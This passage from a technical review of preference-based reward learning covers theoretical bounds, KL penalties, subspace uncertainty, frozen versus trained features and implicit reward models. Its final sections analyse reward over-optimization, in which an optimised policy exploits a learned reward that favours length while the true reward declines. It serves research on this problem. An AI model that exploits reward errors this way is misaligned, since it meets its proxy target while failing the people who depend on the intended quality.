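Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid Σ by measuring uncertainty over reward functions instead of weights. They start with a class of candidate rewards, such as every reward a given network can represent, and find the one that makes the labels most likely. Their confidence set contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance ζ of that maximum. They then choose the policy whose average reward, minus the average under a reference distribution of responses, is highest in the worst case over this set.

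Each candidate can have its own features, so the set covers uncertainty about the representation as well as the head. In the running example, the length-only reward falls behind the true one by about 0.037 in log-likelihood per comparison. With ζ = 10, it stays in the set until about 270 comparisons have been collected. Until then, both rewards affect the choice of a policy that uses the 200-word response as its reference. The true reward puts the longer response 4 below the shorter one, so the policy keeps the shorter one. If the longer response were more accurate in every pair, a length-only reward would fit the labels exactly and stay in the set however many comparisons were collected.

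With probability at least 1 − δ (here a failure probability), the value gap is at most

C κ √(c log(𝒩/δ)/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, c is an unspecified constant and κ is the same as 1/γ in the linear bound when the link is logistic. The bracketing number 𝒩 measures the size of the class. It counts how many pairs of lower and upper functions are needed to enclose the choice probabilities of every candidate, with a gap of at most 1/n between the two. For linear rewards, log 𝒩 is of order d, up to a logarithm. Zhan and colleagues thus recover Zhu and colleagues' linear guarantee with slightly worse logarithmic factors.

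The coverage coefficient C is

C = largest over candidates r of (error of r on the target policy, relative to the reference) / (root-mean-square error of r on compared pairs)

or zero if this is negative. Both errors concern reward differences. Suppose the target policy writes the 200-word response and the reference is the 1,000-word one. The length-only reward is wrong by 6.5 on this comparison and by 0.60 on the training pairs, so C is at least 10.9. If the target and the reference are the same, C is zero, and the learned policy is at least as good as the reference with high probability. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues suggest using one of the two distributions that generated the compared responses as the reference.

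These quantities are all hard to compute for a large network. A network with 6 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, has at most 2 to the power of 96 billion possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 67 billion, so with 50,000 comparisons the square root in the bound is above 1,000 before multiplying by C and κ. This count is far too high, because many settings give the same reward and training reaches only some of them, but nobody knows by how much. C is even harder to compute because it depends on the true reward, which is unknown.

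When one response in each pair comes from the reference distribution, C is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the distribution that generated the pair's other response. For a language model, this ratio multiplies across tokens. A policy that makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely makes the whole response about 17,000 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that some dependence on this ratio is unavoidable in the worst case. Real rewards have more structure than that worst case, but a developer would need to know the structure of the learned features.

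The policy step is also computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the confidence set with a penalty in the objective. Their theorem assumes the true reward is in the class and the optimiser finds the exact maximum, so it does not cover a shortcut that remains because training stopped early.

### Relying on the KL penalty

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL penalty can make the confidence set unnecessary. Its "greedy sampling" draws responses from the usual KL-penalised policy, using the maximum likelihood reward without any correction for uncertainty. It does not always return the highest-scoring response.

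The argument starts from a limit on how far such a policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is the strength of the penalty, the factor exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does the normalising constant. No response can therefore be more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. With β = 1, this limit is about 2.7. A rare response stays rare even if the reward model badly overrates it, which limits the damage from the error.

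The second part of the argument is that the penalised objective is smooth around its best policy. A small reward error changes the policy slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error. Reducing the reward error tenfold reduces the loss a hundredfold. For the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that a gap of at most ε in the penalised value takes

n ≥ (6/β) exp(2/β + 1) × C₀ log(|R|/δ)/ε

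comparisons, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards and C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference model. Halving ε takes only twice as many comparisons, whereas it takes four times as many in Zhan and colleagues' bound, which concerns reward without the KL penalty.

The result gives no practical guarantee for a trained backbone. With log |R| = 67 billion, C₀ = 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 80 trillion comparisons. This number also grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, with the factor in front of C₀ rising from about 120 at β = 1 to 79 billion at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues also define C₀ using the empirical frequencies of responses in the dataset. Taken literally, this makes C₀ infinite whenever the reference model could generate a response that the dataset lacks, which is always true of language.

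The experiments cover the online version, in which the learner collects new comparisons as it goes. The models were linear, with no learned features, and the tests used six actions and β = 1. Greedy sampling improved at nearly the same rate as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, though its total loss was slightly higher.

### Tracking uncertainty in a small subspace

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights and updates it after each label. Doing this for every weight is impractical, since a Gaussian distribution over 6 billion weights has a covariance matrix with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. A common shortcut is to keep a distribution over only the last layer's weights. This treats the trained features as known, which is the same mistake as computing Σ from them.

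Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let all the layers vary, but only in a few directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Az

where θ₀ comes from a short warm-up run on some initial comparisons, and z has 200 coordinates. The columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during the warm-up. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements, then updates a Gaussian distribution over z after each new label. To choose the next pair, the method samples 100 reward models from this distribution and looks for the comparison whose label would tell it most about z.

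PreferenceEKF was tested on 12 simulated control datasets with 60 comparisons each, using synthetic labels and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. On average across the tasks, it predicted held-out preferences at least as well as dropout, a Laplace approximation, a distribution over the last layer and an ensemble of five networks. It was about 5 times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the last-layer method, partly because it did not retrain on old comparisons.

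Better uncertainty estimates should also make the predicted probabilities more reliable, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on one task with three random seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, but an ensemble had a slightly better Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities). None of the methods predicted preferences well on crowdsourced human labels, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to disagreement between raters.

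The method assigns no uncertainty to directions outside the 200. If the warm-up comparisons confound length with accuracy, the network may never move in the direction that separates them, and the filter cannot represent uncertainty about that direction. Random directions don't depend on the warm-up data, and they worked about as well once there were enough of them. But for a model with 6 billion weights, a matrix A with 200 columns would have 1.2 trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models of that size.

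### Frozen and trained features compared

Freezing the features leaves fewer weights to estimate, while training them can add or strengthen features that the head needs. Which effect matters more should depend on the number of labels and how good the features already are.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) provides a direct comparison in simulated robot tasks. A robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil near objects such as a stove and a laptop. How much the distance to each object matters depends on the context. For example, the distance to the stove matters only when the stove is hot.

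The study compared two kinds of representation. The baseline learned a shared encoder from preferences under several different reward functions. The proposed method started from hand-designed features, such as the distance to the stove, and learned how context should change each one. It learned this from queries that each compare how well the robot respects one particular feature in two situations. The study then fitted ten new reward functions on top of each representation, either freezing the representation or continuing to train it.

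For the baseline encoder, freezing and training gave similar accuracy with 5 to 10 comparisons, and freezing was sometimes slightly better. With more comparisons, training the encoder was better. For the context-adjusted features, freezing was consistently better, especially when there were few comparisons. When context affected all three features, the accuracies of the frozen context-adjusted features and of the best baseline were:

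| Task | Adjusted, 5 comparisons | Baseline, 5 | Adjusted, 10 comparisons | Baseline, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

Both kinds of representation had already used 300 queries before these comparisons, so the totals are larger than they look. The design also favours the frozen features. Every true reward in the simulation was a linear combination of three context-adjusted features, so a head with three weights was enough once the features were roughly right. The simulated raters also made few errors. The study therefore supports freezing features that are known to be suitable, but it doesn't show how often a language model's hidden layer provides such features.

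The context-adjusted features also show how gaps in coverage affect a learned representation. When the stove is off, its distance should not matter, but the learned feature still varied with distance. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute such errors to random sampling that misses important regions. The stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so the training data would almost never include a stove that was completely off. They did not see these errors in a study with 12 people, where the stove had a few fixed heat settings.

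In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep label noise out of the features by learning them without preference labels. They first train an encoder to predict how a robot's state will change after an action, using recordings pooled across users. They then freeze the encoder, sort the users into a few groups and fit one reward head per group to labels marking short recordings as good or bad. These features count as fixed even though a neural network learned them, because the preference labels cannot change them.

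To measure the encoder's contribution, they replaced it with an ordinary multilayer network. The average satisfaction of 30 simulated users with the resulting policies was:

| Simulated robot | Frozen pretrained encoder | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.417 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.643 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.512 |

The pretrained encoder did better on all four, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the replacement also lacked the pretraining. It does not show what would happen if the pretrained encoder were trained further on the labels. The size of the gain also depends on the other components. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, users were slightly more satisfied when Kim and colleagues removed both the encoder and a stabilising step in their grouping algorithm than when they removed the encoder alone.

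An encoder trained to predict the next state also keeps only information that helps with prediction. For a walking robot, this probably includes speed and posture, which are also what these simulated users judged. It is less likely to include, for example, whether the robot's gait looks friendly. For language, PAL's results on synthetic length preferences are a case where training the backbone helped.

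### Regularising the hidden states

A developer can train the backbone but penalise changes that destroy what it learned in pretraining, which is a compromise between freezing it and training it freely. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang et al., 2024) keeps the layer that predicts words, which developers usually discard, next to the new reward head, and trains their shared hidden states on the preference loss and a text-generation loss together. Yang and colleagues report better accuracy on data unlike the training set and less over-optimization.

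In the running example, a hidden state that encodes only length is useless for predicting words, so the text loss discourages the backbone from discarding the content of the response. The hidden state is then more likely to retain information about accuracy, which the head can use. But the text loss doesn't constrain the head's weights. If length and accuracy always go together in the comparisons, the head can still reward length, even if the hidden state also encodes accuracy.

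### Explicit and implicit reward models

DPO also trains the backbone, but it computes the reward from the probabilities of the response's tokens, whereas an explicit reward model applies a head to a hidden state. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2025) concludes that this difference makes implicit reward models like DPO's rely more on superficial, token-level cues, so they often do worse than explicit ones when the wording changes.

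A one-token example makes the difference clear. A language model gives token y the probability proportional to exp(u_y·h(x)), where h(x) is the hidden state after the prompt and u_y is a vector belonging to that token. Suppose we train only these token vectors. The implicit reward difference between two tokens is then

β((u₁ − u₁⁰) − (u₂ − u₂⁰))·h(x)

where u⁰ denotes the values in the reference model. The normalising constant cancels, so a comparison of "yes" with "no" changes only the vectors for "yes" and "no". If a test pair compares "sure" with "nope", and neither word was in the training data, the implicit reward difference is exactly zero.

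An explicit reward model applies one weight vector to the hidden state after the response, h(x, y). If the backbone gives "sure" a similar hidden state to "yes", and "nope" a similar one to "no", weights learned from comparing "yes" with "no" also rank "sure" and "nope" correctly. The contrast with DPO is weaker in practice, because full DPO training also changes the hidden states, which all tokens share. But it offers an explanation other than sparsity for the advantage that Shi and colleagues found for explicit reward models on small datasets.

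Explicit reward models can also learn shortcuts. They generalise between responses whose hidden states are similar, and the hidden states of two long responses may be as similar as those of two accurate ones.

### Reward over-optimization

A reward model can predict preferences well on ordinary responses and still be a poor target for an optimiser. Suppose that the average accuracy of responses is 0.2 at 100 words and rises by 0.4 for every extra 100 words, as in the compared pairs, until it reaches its maximum of 1. The length-only reward and the true reward are then:

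| Length in words | Average accuracy | Length-only reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.1 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.90 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.16 | −3 |

Optimising the learned reward also raises the true reward until responses reach 300 words. Beyond that, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A developer whose comparisons were all between responses of 100 to 300 words could not detect this from held-out pairs of the same kind.

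Random error alone does not produce such a decline. If the learned and true rewards of reference responses follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the average true reward always rises with the learned one. Noise in the reward model then makes optimisation less effective but not harmful. The true reward falls only if its relationship to the learned reward changes among the responses the optimiser favours, as it does here when accuracy reaches its limit.

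Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, used it to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by picking the best of many responses or by reinforcement learning. With D for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward was close to

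D(a − bD) for best-of-N, and D(a − b log D) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at D = a/(2b) and the second at D = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to higher true rewards.

In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not noticeably improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' theorem, which requires enough comparisons for the reward error to be small on responses near the reference model. A penalty can keep the policy close enough to its starting point that the reward model is still reliable, but it does not correct a preference for longer responses within that range.

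Over-optimization therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the reward model. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on rewards learned from 60 comparisons, using an algorithm that learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. These policies performed about as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. Their performance was similar across reward-learning methods, even though the methods differed in how well they predicted preferences. An algorithm restricted to recorded actions has little opportunity to exploit reward errors elsewhere, so these results don't show that the same rewards would avoid over-optimization under reinforcement learning that can generate new behaviour.
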